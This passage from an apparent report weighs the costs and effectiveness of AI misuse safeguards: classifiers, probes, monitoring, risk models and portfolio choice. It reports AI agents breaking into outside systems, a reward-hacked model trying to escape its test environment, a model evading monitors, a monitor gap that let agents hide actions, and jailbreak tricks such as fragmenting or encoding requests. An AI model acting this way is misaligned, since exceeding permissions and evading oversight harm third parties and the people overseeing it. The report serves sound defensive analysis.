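Unfamiliar accidental faults can cause similar problems. In each test, Zheng and colleagues left one kind of fault out of the data used to set up the controller, then ran the controller on that fault. With a nominal risk target of 5 percent, the rate of unsafe actions rose to 26 percent when it was unclear whether an earlier action had gone through, and to 16 percent when an update was only partly complete. The rate stayed below 5 percent in the other four tests, in one case because the controller sent every task to a person. An attacker who could cause faults deliberately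 would look for one that the developer had not prepared for, so the risk under attack could exceed 26 percent.

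## Costs and results reported from systems in service

AI companies can measure what a safeguard costs on real traffic and how well it resists attackers who work for a reward, neither of which can be measured in experiments on small models. Several companies published such figures in 2025 and 2026, and almost all the figures are self-reported. They are better evidence of cost than of protection, because no company ran the same service with and without the safeguard and counted the harm.

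### Anthropic's weapons filter

Anthropic has published costs for two generations of the same filter. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, which blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden topics. A language model uses the list to generate example conversations, and Anthropic trains two classifiers on them. One classifier reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop the model partway through.

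Sharma and colleagues had people attack a prototype of the filter and measured the running cost of a different version. About 183 active participants, offered rewards of up to $15,000, spent an estimated 4,720 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None of their reports achieved this, even though an answer counted if it had half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product.

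The second version used a smaller model for the classifiers and a longer list of permitted topics. It added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model and refused an extra 0.38 percent of conversations, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000. It blocked 95 percent of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for the model's own refusal training. This version covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues used the same method to cover the prototype's full range of weapons, the classifiers refused about 1.74 percent of traffic. The human attackers tested neither of these cheaper versions, so the 4,720 hours of testing and the 23.7 percent overhead belong to different points on the frontier.

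Sharma and colleagues also tested a sample of the attackers' prompts against different sets of safeguards. The prompts succeeded 16 percent of the time against a model with no safety training and 14 percent against one with refusal training. Adding the input classifier lowered the rate to 2 percent, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5 percent. This comparison is a poor measure of refusal training's value, because the participants wrote these prompts to beat the whole system, often disguising the question so heavily that even an unprotected model revealed little. Attackers who faced refusal training alone would have written different prompts and probably succeeded much more often than 14 percent of the time.

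### How the cost fell

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) begins with two weaknesses in the first design. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a forbidden question through a long harmless text, such as computer code, and ask the model to put them together. They could also have the model answer in a private code, for instance by calling chemicals food flavourings, so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the request. These tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two attacks of this kind cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74 percent to 49 and 32 percent.

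Anthropic first replaced its separate input and output classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the request and the answer together. Attackers then found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt. The cost rose by 50 percent because a larger model now read the answers.

The next change was a cascade, in which a classifier about a third as expensive as the main one screened all traffic and passed on roughly 10 percent. The cascade and a more efficient main classifier together cut the cost of the exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4. The new main classifier alone cut it by a factor of three, so the cascade contributed less.

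The small first classifier still accounted for about 77 percent of the remaining cost, and Anthropic replaced it with a linear probe. The probe calculates a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, which the model already produces as it writes. In an example with open models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to the main classifier, and the final decision combines both scores.

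| System | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design, two classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and main classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious weakness here means a method that got at least half the normal detail on more than five of eight forbidden questions. The final system has the lowest rate of serious weaknesses, but that rate depends on a single find. At the first design's rate, attackers would have found about 3.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12 percent of the time by luck. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and reward rules between rounds. Expert attackers outside the reward programme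 did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

Finds per attempt also differ greatly from the attack success rate of a whole campaign. The single find against the final system took 30 hours, and a determined group could easily spend that long.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 2025 figure of 0.38 percent, but their rebuilt version of the first design refused only 0.073 percent of traffic. Most of the improvement therefore came from changes other than the cascade and the probe, or from differences in measurement. The final system refuses slightly more traffic than the two-stage cascade, so neither is better on both computing use and refusal rate.

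### The 5 percent figure

The final system's 3.5 percent is a share of the first design's cost, not of the model's running cost. If the first design still added 23.7 percent to the running cost, as the 2025 version did, the final system would add about 0.8 percent and the two-stage cascade about 6.6 percent.

Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, gives a figure between these two. He says Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers account for close to 5 percent of total inference costs (the cost of running the models) "in some models", but doesn't specify which models or which version of the classifiers. Anthropic was still testing the probe version on live traffic in December 2025, so his figure may describe an earlier one. The same classifier also takes up a larger share of the cost of a small model than of a large one. A developer could reasonably start with an estimate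 of 1 to 7 percent for a classifier of this kind and then measure its own costs.

As computing gets cheaper, false refusals make up more of the total cost. With the 2025 figures, refusals cost more than computing only if wrongly refusing a request costs more than about 62 times as much as answering one. With an overhead of 0.8 percent and a refusal rate of 0.05 percent, that threshold is about 17 times. Both calculations treat every refusal as wrong, although some presumably stopped real attempts at misuse.

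### Google's probes and unfamiliar traffic

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job. When a probe passed uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made slightly fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, though the margins of error overlapped, and cost about a fiftieth as much. Google has since put probes into service on Gemini. The published error rates come from test sets that Google assembled, not from the live service.

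The probes often failed on traffic unlike their training data. Kramár and colleagues trained most of them on short prompts, then tested them on prompts with an attack somewhere in hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code. The simplest probe missed 99 percent of these attacks because it averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a few dangerous lines hardly change the result.

Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt avoids that problem but gives the probe far more chances to raise a false alarm. One such design caught every long attack but wrongly flagged 82 percent of ordinary long prompts. The design Kramár and colleagues chose for further tests takes weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average.

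| Test | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
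| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe solved most of the problem with long prompts without being trained on them. Kramár and colleagues also trained another probe directly on long prompts. It missed only 1.3 percent of the long attacks, but training it cost 22 times as much. A developer that retrains its probes with every new model can get nearly the same result for less money with the selected probe's design.

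Attacks spread over several turns and attacks that another model has rewritten as stories remain a serious weakness. The selected probe missed about twice as many of each as Flash did. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

The overall score partly obscures this weakness because it weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. With that weighting, the selected probe's error is 2.64 percent and Flash's is 2.04 percent. If a developer gave misses more weight, the probe on its own would look much worse than Flash.

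### What companies report about monitoring

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to computing costs, much more than Anthropic's figures for its filter, but the two systems do different jobs. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the 20 percent is a share of the computing being monitored, mainly training runs and tests in which a model uses tools. Probes check every token and pass possible problems to a series of more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and its whole sequence of actions. A filter for one topic in one conversation has far less to process. OpenAI also says the cost varies a lot between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not bill customers for it.

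Human review can be a small part of a monitoring system. AiNews reports that an earlier OpenAI monitor checked tens of millions of tasks by internal coding agents over about five months and sent about 1,000 conversations to people, or around seven a day. Many of these came from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. A small number of alerts keeps staff costs down, but it doesn't show how many problems the monitor missed.

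Figures on detection time are harder to compare. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work. These are targets, and OpenAI does not say in its post how often staff meet them.

Anthropic took much longer to detect its earliest known incident of a model breaking into outside systems. US Representative Greg Casar wrote in a letter to the company that the incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic started looking two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.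 A fast monitor would not have helped with the runs it didn't cover. Average detection times would also be too low, because they leave out incidents that nobody ever finds.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also found several vulnerabilities in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

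Responding to an incident can cost far more than looking for weaknesses in advance. Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic paid participants in the 2025 reward programme $95,000, or about $20 for each estimated hour of attack. These sums aren't directly comparable, because the first is an outside estimate and the reward programme's participants weren't looking for that kind of incident. Neither sum includes the cost of the companies' own staff.

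On account bans, *Path to Astra* mentions "offline detection and threat disruption", but OpenAI does not say there how many accounts it closed, how long the misuse had lasted or how many reviewers it employs. A count of bans would not be enough to calculate the attack success rate for M in the invented example, because a developer would also need to know how many people misused the service without being banned and how many banned users came back under another name.

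Monitors can also become less effective as models change. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and can sometimes evade internal monitors when testers tell it to.

### Delay and staff time

In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks for rewards. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. After another incident in September, it again paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October. OpenAI says the summer's security work was very costly and delayed its research, but it gives no figure.

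A two-week pause in training may delay a release by less than two weeks, because other work can continue. Fortune reports that OpenAI continued other research and product work during the pause. A developer estimating the weeks of delay in its cost formula should therefore count the change in the release date, not the length of the pause.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in an effort that began in early April, months before its July disclosures. This effort was separate from the later staff moves that Mathur reported. Some researchers also left model training for safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. If the 150 engineers spent two to three months on this, the effort used 25 to 38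 person-years of their time, and the company also lost the value of the features they would otherwise have built.

Anthropic also slowed training. In February it threw away three days of training on one model after signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to earn rewards without doing the task. In April it froze changes to its training environments (the tasks and scoring rules used in reinforcement learning) for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks. After the July incidents it paused higher-risk environments for several weeks to allow time for real-time monitoring and stronger isolation, the company told Axios (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

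Anthropic has a comparison for one part of this work. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed reward hacking. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that flawed environments can make a model dangerous. It doesn't measure what the month's freeze achieved, because only a minority of the environments in a normal training run are flawed, and Anthropic admits that some still got through.

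Most of this spending is meant to stop models from exceeding their instructions and to protect Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems from intruders, so attack success rates measure little of its benefit. *Path to Astra* claims, based on tests run after the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI's production safeguards would have prevented it. If that is right, part of the problem was where OpenAI had applied its safeguards, and extending them to internal tests may have been cheaper than developing new ones.

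### Which pressures lead to efficient spending

A frontier helps predict what developers will do only if they seek the most safety per unit of cost. Buck Shlegeris, in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, argues that they do this under some pressures but not others. He first considers a developer that takes the risks as seriously as he does but has to hurry, perhaps because a less careful competitor is close behind. He argues that this developer will spend its limited safety budget where it reduces risk most.

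A developer that cares less about the risks may also spend efficiently if well-informed people can bargain with it. For example, valuable employees could threaten to leave unless the company accepts safety measures up to some total cost. If the employees choose the measures, they will pick those they think reduce risk most for that cost.

The choice of safeguards changes when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs or less information. A company trying to calm staff who criticize it will buy whatever calms them at the lowest cost. Outside assessors need arguments that persuade their audience, and lawmakers have to choose measures in advance that inspectors can check. The chosen measures may then be the easiest to explain, demand or verify, and may do little about the largest risks.

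In principle, a regulator could avoid this by limiting the total risk and letting the company find the cheapest way to meet the limit. Shlegeris doubts this would work for the risk of AI systems taking control. He expects the true risk to be so high that a government that believed it would take much more drastic action. A company that met the limit would therefore probably have done so with an inaccurate risk assessment. For this reason, he favours safeguards that outsiders can test even if the company isn't sincere, such as the control techniques his own organisation studies.

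Anthropic's filter fits the efficient case fairly well. The company cut the filter's computing cost to a small fraction of what it had been, apparently without weakening it, and the choice of a probe over a small classifier is too technical to impress the public. But this shows efficiency only within one safeguard. Cunningham and colleagues did not ask whether the same staff could have reduced more risk by working on refusal training or account monitoring.

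The April staff move also seems to have started inside Anthropic, which says its security team saw the company's exposure growing faster than its defences. However, teams returned to their old work when they met fixed conditions, which is closer to capping risk than to comparing marginal returns.

OpenAI's pauses are more ambiguous. They followed a public failure, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) places the changes amid growing scrutiny of the leading AI companies. A pause is also easy to announce and understand. But Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own safety framework already required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI used the time for isolation and monitoring that outsiders could barely see. Shlegeris would not expect that from a company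 that only wanted to appear careful.

Some outside pressure also raised demanding technical questions. Casar's letter focuses on an easily understood number, the three months before detection. But Casar also asks Anthropic for evidence other than the model's own transcripts, because one model had correctly recognised that an action would be a real attack and then concluded that it was in a simulation. A good answer to that request might reduce risk more than a faster alert would.

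These cases don't show how often Shlegeris is right, since the companies reported their own reasons and nobody knows what they would have done without the pressure. They do suggest that a measure can be both easy to verify and efficient. Amodei worries that competitors will save money by removing their classifiers, which no rule requires them to keep. A regulator could check fairly cheaply that a company runs a filter on all its traffic, but it would need skilled attackers to find out whether the filter works.

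## Expert estimates and risk models that turn attack success into expected harm

A developer pays for safeguards to prevent harm, but most tests measure only attack success. Two kinds of misuse with the same attack success rate can do very different amounts of damage, because they may differ in how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how much the model helps and how much damage each successful attack does.

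Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 percent of attempts succeed for both online fraud and sabotage of power plants. Fraudsters make 10,000 attempts a year, and each success costs the victim $1,000, so the expected yearly loss is $1 million. Saboteurs make only 5 attempts a year, but each success costs $1 billion, so the expected yearly loss is $500 million.

Some of that loss would occur without the model. If 9 percent of the frauds would have succeeded without it, the model adds only $100,000 a year. If 2 percent of the sabotage attempts would have succeeded without it, the model adds $400 million. Researchers call this added harm "uplift". Data on harm caused by AI is scarce, so risk models that estimate uplift rely heavily on expert judgement.

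### The uplift model

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could turn tests of safeguards into an estimate of expected harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level. The paper's example concerns a hypothetical AI assistant and novice attackers, who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the attacker spends more than two weeks on it.

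The developer first estimates the risk without the assistant. Experts draw a time-cost curve, p(t), which gives the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it. They also estimate how long attackers are willing to keep trying, the number of attempts per year, a, and the damage per success, D. The yearly risk is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where f(t) describes how the attackers' willingness to spend time is distributed. The integral is the average chance of success over all attackers, from those who soon give up to those who persist for months. In this model, aD is the yearly loss if every attempt succeeded, so it gives the developer an estimate of the price of harm.

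Next, the developer repeats the calculation for an assistant without safeguards. Experts use tests of the assistant's dangerous capabilities to draw a second time-cost curve, which rises sooner because the assistant saves attackers time.

The third step is to work out how much later the safeguards make each point on that curve. A red team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long the team spends evading the safeguards. Suppose an attacker with unrestricted access would need 200 requests and make 10 a day, finishing in 20 days. If evading the safeguards for those requests adds 30 days, the attacker has the same chance of success on day 50 as they would have had on day 20 without the safeguards. The developer shifts every point on the curve in this way, recalculates the risk and subtracts the risk without the assistant. The result is the uplift that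 remains with the safeguards in place.

This method can also estimate the value of account bans, which most tests leave out of their attack success rates. Clymer and colleagues suggest letting red-team members keep their accounts but telling them when they would have been banned. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and the developer adds that time for each ban.

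Skilled attackers testing Anthropic's latest weapons filter found one serious weakness, which took them 30 hours. In the uplift model, 30 hours adds less than one working week to an attempt that lasts at least two weeks, so the delay would deter few people who were already willing to spend months. A novice would probably need longer than the skilled attackers did, and would have to start again if Anthropic fixed the weakness.

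### Casual and determined attackers

The effect of making attacks take more effort depends on who the attackers are. In this invented example, 100 casual and 10 determined attackers consider an attack each year, and anyone who spends the required time succeeds. The attack takes 16 weeks without the assistant, 4 weeks with an unprotected assistant, and 8 weeks with a safeguarded one.

| All figures invented | Weeks needed | Casual attackers who persist | Determined attackers who persist | Successful attacks |
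|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 16 | 0 of 100 | 7 of 10 | 7 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 4 | 20 of 100 | 9 of 10 | 29 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 8 | 4 of 100 | 8 of 10 | 12 |

Doubling the effort stops 16 of the 20 casual attackers who would have succeeded, but only 1 of the 9 determined ones. Successful attacks fall by 59 percent.

Now suppose a determined attacker does ten times as much damage as a casual one. Total harm falls from 110 units to 84, or by only 24 percent. Of those 84 units, 70 would have occurred without the assistant, so its contribution falls from 40 units to 14. Doubling the effort again, to 16 weeks, would remove that contribution, but the developer can't prevent the other 70 units by making its own assistant harder to misuse.

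Clymer and colleagues use one damage figure for every success, so a developer facing both kinds of attacker should run the model separately for each. The baseline should include any similar help attackers could get from another company's model, which would reduce the uplift attributed to the developer's own model.

### When the uplift model applies

The model assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, so it leaves out people who decide to attack only because the assistant makes it easier. It also assumes that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, so it would understate the value of a safeguard that deters people who fear being reported to the police. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, but say developers can choose values that err on the side of caution. They also warn that too much caution would cause false alarms and burden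 companies unnecessarily.

Clymer and colleagues used the model to simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly disabled every safeguard. With their example inputs, risk took three months to exceed the permitted level, because attackers still needed time to carry out their plans. A developer that improved its safeguards or restricted access within one month would act in time. That response would be far too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause a disaster within days, but they leave such threats for future work.

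They call their method a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs. It still helps with spending decisions because it shows which facts matter. Before paying for a safeguard that adds two weeks to an attack, a developer should ask how many attackers would give up in that time.

### Actors, attempts, steps and damage

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) account for the possibility that AI could change the number of attackers as well as their chance of success. Most of them work at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management. They calculate the yearly harm from a particular kind of attack by multiplying four factors: the number of actors, the attempts per actor, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They break the chance of success down into the steps an attacker must complete.

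They first estimate each factor without AI, using past incidents and other records. They then ask experts how that factor would change if attackers had an AI system of a given ability, defined by benchmark tasks. For example, they might tell an expert that a certain programming task is the hardest a model can solve, then ask the expert to estimate the chance that a criminal group with that model could write working malware.

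For each estimate, the experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. They discuss their answers as a group and then revise them individually. A computer simulation repeatedly draws values from these ranges to produce a distribution of total harm.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine cyberattack scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Ransomware attacks on small firms alone required 50 estimates from each expert, so the nine worked only on that scenario. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 give estimates as five invented experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values.

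The best AI systems of October 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates rose further for a hypothetical system that could solve every task in the two benchmarks used, Cybench and BountyBench. We can infer little about today's risk from these results, because newer models are much more capable.

### How wide the estimates are

For ransomware attacks on small firms, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average. The two groups disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, where the simulated estimates were up to 70 percent lower. Because these differences multiply, the human experts' estimates of how much AI increased total risk were in some cases more than ten times the simulated ones.

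The human experts also disagreed most about quantities, and this disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. In the distribution of total risk based on their estimates, the average was higher than three quarters of the values. A minority of very high values therefore had a large effect on the average, which a developer would use to calculate expected harm.

A small change in an expert's range can have the same effect. For quantities, the cyber study calculates the average as (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest)/6, where the lowest and highest values are fitted to the expert's stated range. If the lowest value is 1, the best guess is 2 and the highest is 30, the average is 6.5. If the highest value drops to 5, the average falls to about 2.3, even though the best guess is still 2.

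Something similar happened in the two scenarios where AI appeared to reduce harm (espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms). The simulated experts estimated that AI tools might slow skilled attackers slightly, but their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those given without AI. Murray and colleagues think both effects contributed to the fall in estimated harm. A developer that took the result at face value might conclude that these attackers needed no attention.

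Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They consider the models more useful for comparing risks and setting priorities.

### Finding the step where a safeguard would help most

Breaking an attack into steps can show where AI help matters most. In this hypothetical attack, the attacker must complete three steps, and each step's probability assumes the earlier steps succeeded.

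| Step (all figures invented) | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Fall in attack success if a safeguard removes AI help with this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a target | 0.90 | 0.95 | 5% |
| Break in | 0.10 | 0.40 | 75% |
| Steal the data | 0.50 | 0.60 | 17% |

AI raises the chance of completing the whole attack from 0.045 to 0.228. A filter that removed all AI help with breaking in would lower that chance to 0.057, while one that removed help with finding a target would lower it only to 0.216. A developer that could afford only one narrow filter should therefore aim it at breaking in, unless that filter would cost much more or block far more legitimate work. It could wrongly refuse many requests, because security professionals also need to test whether they can break into systems.

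Murray and colleagues similarly measured how much each factor contributed to the change in risk in their nine scenarios. No single factor dominated, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. Based on the estimates, AI appeared to help most with getting into a system, running malicious code and doing the final damage, but this varied greatly between scenarios. A safeguard designed around one scenario may therefore do little in another.

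The cyber study assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system, so it does not estimate what any safeguard achieves. Murray and colleagues suggest adding the probability that an attacker gets this access. A developer should apply that probability only to the uplift, not to the whole risk. In the example above, AI raises the chance of success by 0.183, from 0.045 to 0.228. If safeguards kept 80 percent of attackers from getting any AI help, attack success would fall to 0.045 + 0.2 × 0.183, or about 0.08. Multiplying 0.228 by 0.2 would give 0.046, which wrongly assumes that most attackers would stop if they couldn't use AI.

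### What experts say about safeguards

A developer could instead ask experts which measures work. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures. The experts rated three measures highest: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, pre-release audits by outsiders, and pre-release risk assessments. More than 60 percent agreed that each was effective in all four risk areas covered. They gave low ratings to training models to be harmless and making them unlearn dangerous knowledge.

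This survey is now mainly of historical interest, and it measured opinions about effectiveness, not actual effects. Only about a quarter of the people invited took part, and 7.9 percent of those who did worked in industry. The researchers told participants to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and competently overseen, none of which a developer can assume when deciding whether to hire more reviewers or retrain its model. The top-rated measures also work mostly by revealing problems that someone then has to fix, so they don't have an attack success rate of their own.

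Newer surveys cover different questions. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, consulted 24 US-based experts about laws and policies. Noetel (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describes a study in which 272 experts rated the probability and severity of 24 risks. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* reports that the experts gave 18 of those risks more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes if current trends continue. Ratings like these might persuade a developer to spend more on safety in general, but they don't help it choose between a filter and a monitoring team.

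Lists of possible measures are much easier to find than figures for their effects. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2025) collects 831 measures from 13 documents, including the 2024 survey, and fits all but 16 into a taxonomy. Testing and auditing account for 127 measures, risk management for 125 and monitoring after release for 50. Measures to align a model with human goals and values rarely appear, although the researchers consider them fundamentally important. They warn that how often a measure appears does not show how important it is or how widely companies use it.

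The researchers recorded an identifier, a name and a description for each measure, but not its cost or how much it reduced harm. Many of the source documents also omitted which risk a measure was meant to address. A developer can use the list to check for safeguards it has overlooked, but it would have to find nearly all the numbers for a frontier elsewhere.

### How far to trust the estimates

Experts are most useful for describing how an attack works and roughly estimating its scale. A cybersecurity specialist may know that criminals can buy stolen passwords, which makes a safeguard against password theft less valuable than it looks. Specialists may also be able to estimate whether a kind of attack involves tens of people or thousands, even if they can't give an exact number.

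More detailed models do not always produce better estimates. Breaking an attack into smaller steps makes each one easier to judge, but Murray and colleagues point out that experts may then imagine different versions of the attack, and the combined estimate may not describe any real attack. Errors also accumulate when the factors are multiplied. Suppose each of the four factors is typically wrong by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is typically wrong by a factor of about 4. If all four factors are twice as high as they should be, the total is 16 times too high.

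The factors can also affect each other. If AI doubles the chance of success, more people may find the attack worth trying. Murray and colleagues do not model this link, so an expert who estimates the number of attackers separately may miss part of the increase.

Experts are least reliable on rare events. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 successful attacks cost $1 million and the other costs $10 billion. The average is about $11 million, but an expert who thinks of a typical attack will say $1 million. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably underestimates such risks and recommend modelling them separately.

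Anchoring is another problem. People who see a number before making their own estimate tend to stay close to it, and the reviewers in the cyber study received finished estimates to check. The researchers tested one reviewer by altering 3 of 12 probabilities and the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is mildly reassuring, but a reviewer who notices three planted errors may still accept a wrong figure that looks plausible.

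Feedback could correct some of these mistakes. If a model predicted a tenfold rise in losses from cyberattacks and yearly records showed no change, its users would have good reason to revise it. Biological attacks offer much less feedback. If no attack of a certain kind had occurred in 20 years, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15 a year at 95 percent confidence. If one expert had estimated 0.1 a year and another 0.001, a hundredfold difference, nobody could tell from the record which was right. The 272 experts gave forecasts covering five years, which MIT Sloan describes as short enough for grounded assessments, but nobody can fully check them before about 2030.

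These weaknesses matter less when an error affects every portfolio equally. If every portfolio faces the same attackers, overestimating their number tenfold does not change the portfolios' ranking by expected harm. But it does change how much the developer should spend, and it can change the ranking if one safeguard mainly stops casual attackers and another stops determined ones.

In the invented example of three safeguards, suppose experts can only narrow the price of harm to between 10 and 100. That rules out buying nothing or refusal training alone, but the best choice could still be the filter alone, the filter with either of the other safeguards, or all three. If they put the price between 100 and 1,000, the range still spans a factor of ten, but the developer should buy all three safeguards at any price in that range.

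## Choosing a portfolio when costs and effects are uncertain

Most of the figures that go into a frontier are ranges, as is the price of harm. The developer can work out how each portfolio would perform under each possibility it can't rule out. It then needs a rule for weighing those possibilities, and sensible rules can favour different portfolios.

### Four sources of uncertainty

Some quantities have a true value that the developer doesn't know, such as the share of current attacks that a filter misses or the staff time that monitoring will take. Tests and trials can narrow the range of possible values, and the developer can reasonably describe the remaining uncertainty by assigning a probability to each value.

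The correlation between safeguards' failures needs separate treatment because tests of each safeguard alone don't reveal it. In the invented example, attack success against refusal training and the filter together (T+F) is either 0.08 or 0.144, depending on this correlation.

It is harder to assign probabilities to the behaviour of attackers who respond to the safeguards. Suppose a filter stops 99 of 100 known disguises for a harmful request. If attackers choose disguises at random, 1 percent of attacks get through, but nearly all will once an attacker finds the disguise that works and shares it. Past frequencies are a poor guide to what attackers will do once they know the defence, so it is safer to plan for the best attack available to them.

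Costs and threats also change over time. Anthropic cut the computing cost of its weapons filter to a small fraction of the original within about a year, so an old cost estimate could lead a developer to reject a filter that is now cheap. The threat may also grow. In Sytsma's (2026) model in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, after a leading developer demonstrates a new AI capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall and more and more actors have a reason to acquire it. A developer that relies on the current number of capable attackers may therefore underestimate how many there will be next year.

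### Turning the frontier into a band

Repeated random sampling, often called Monte Carlo simulation, shows how uncertain values affect the frontier. The developer sets a range for each uncertain quantity and a probability for each part of that range. A computer draws one value for each quantity, calculates the cost and attack success of every portfolio, and records which portfolios are on the frontier. After thousands of draws, the developer has a range of frontiers and knows how often each portfolio was on the frontier.

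Suppose the filter (F) in the invented example lets through between 0.1 and 0.3 of attacks, and monitoring (M) costs between 4 and 8 units, with every value in each range equally likely. The other figures stay the same, and failures are independent. We can work out this case exactly.

| Budget (all figures invented) | Lowest attack success, single estimates | Lowest attack success, middle of the draws | Range covering 90% of draws |
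|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.088 to 0.232 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.044 to 0.116 |
| 12 | 0.032 | 0.067 | 0.036 to 0.104 |

With a budget of 12, the single estimates were too optimistic. The estimate for monitoring was 4, which would let the developer buy all three safeguards. But 4 is the bottom of the range, so the three together cost more than 12 in almost every draw, and the developer can afford only two.

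Six of the eight portfolios are on the frontier in every draw. The portfolio containing only M is on it in only a quarter of draws, because F is cheaper and more effective whenever monitoring costs more than 5. T+M, which is not worth buying under the single estimates, is on the frontier in one draw in eight, when the filter is worse than expected and monitoring is cheap.

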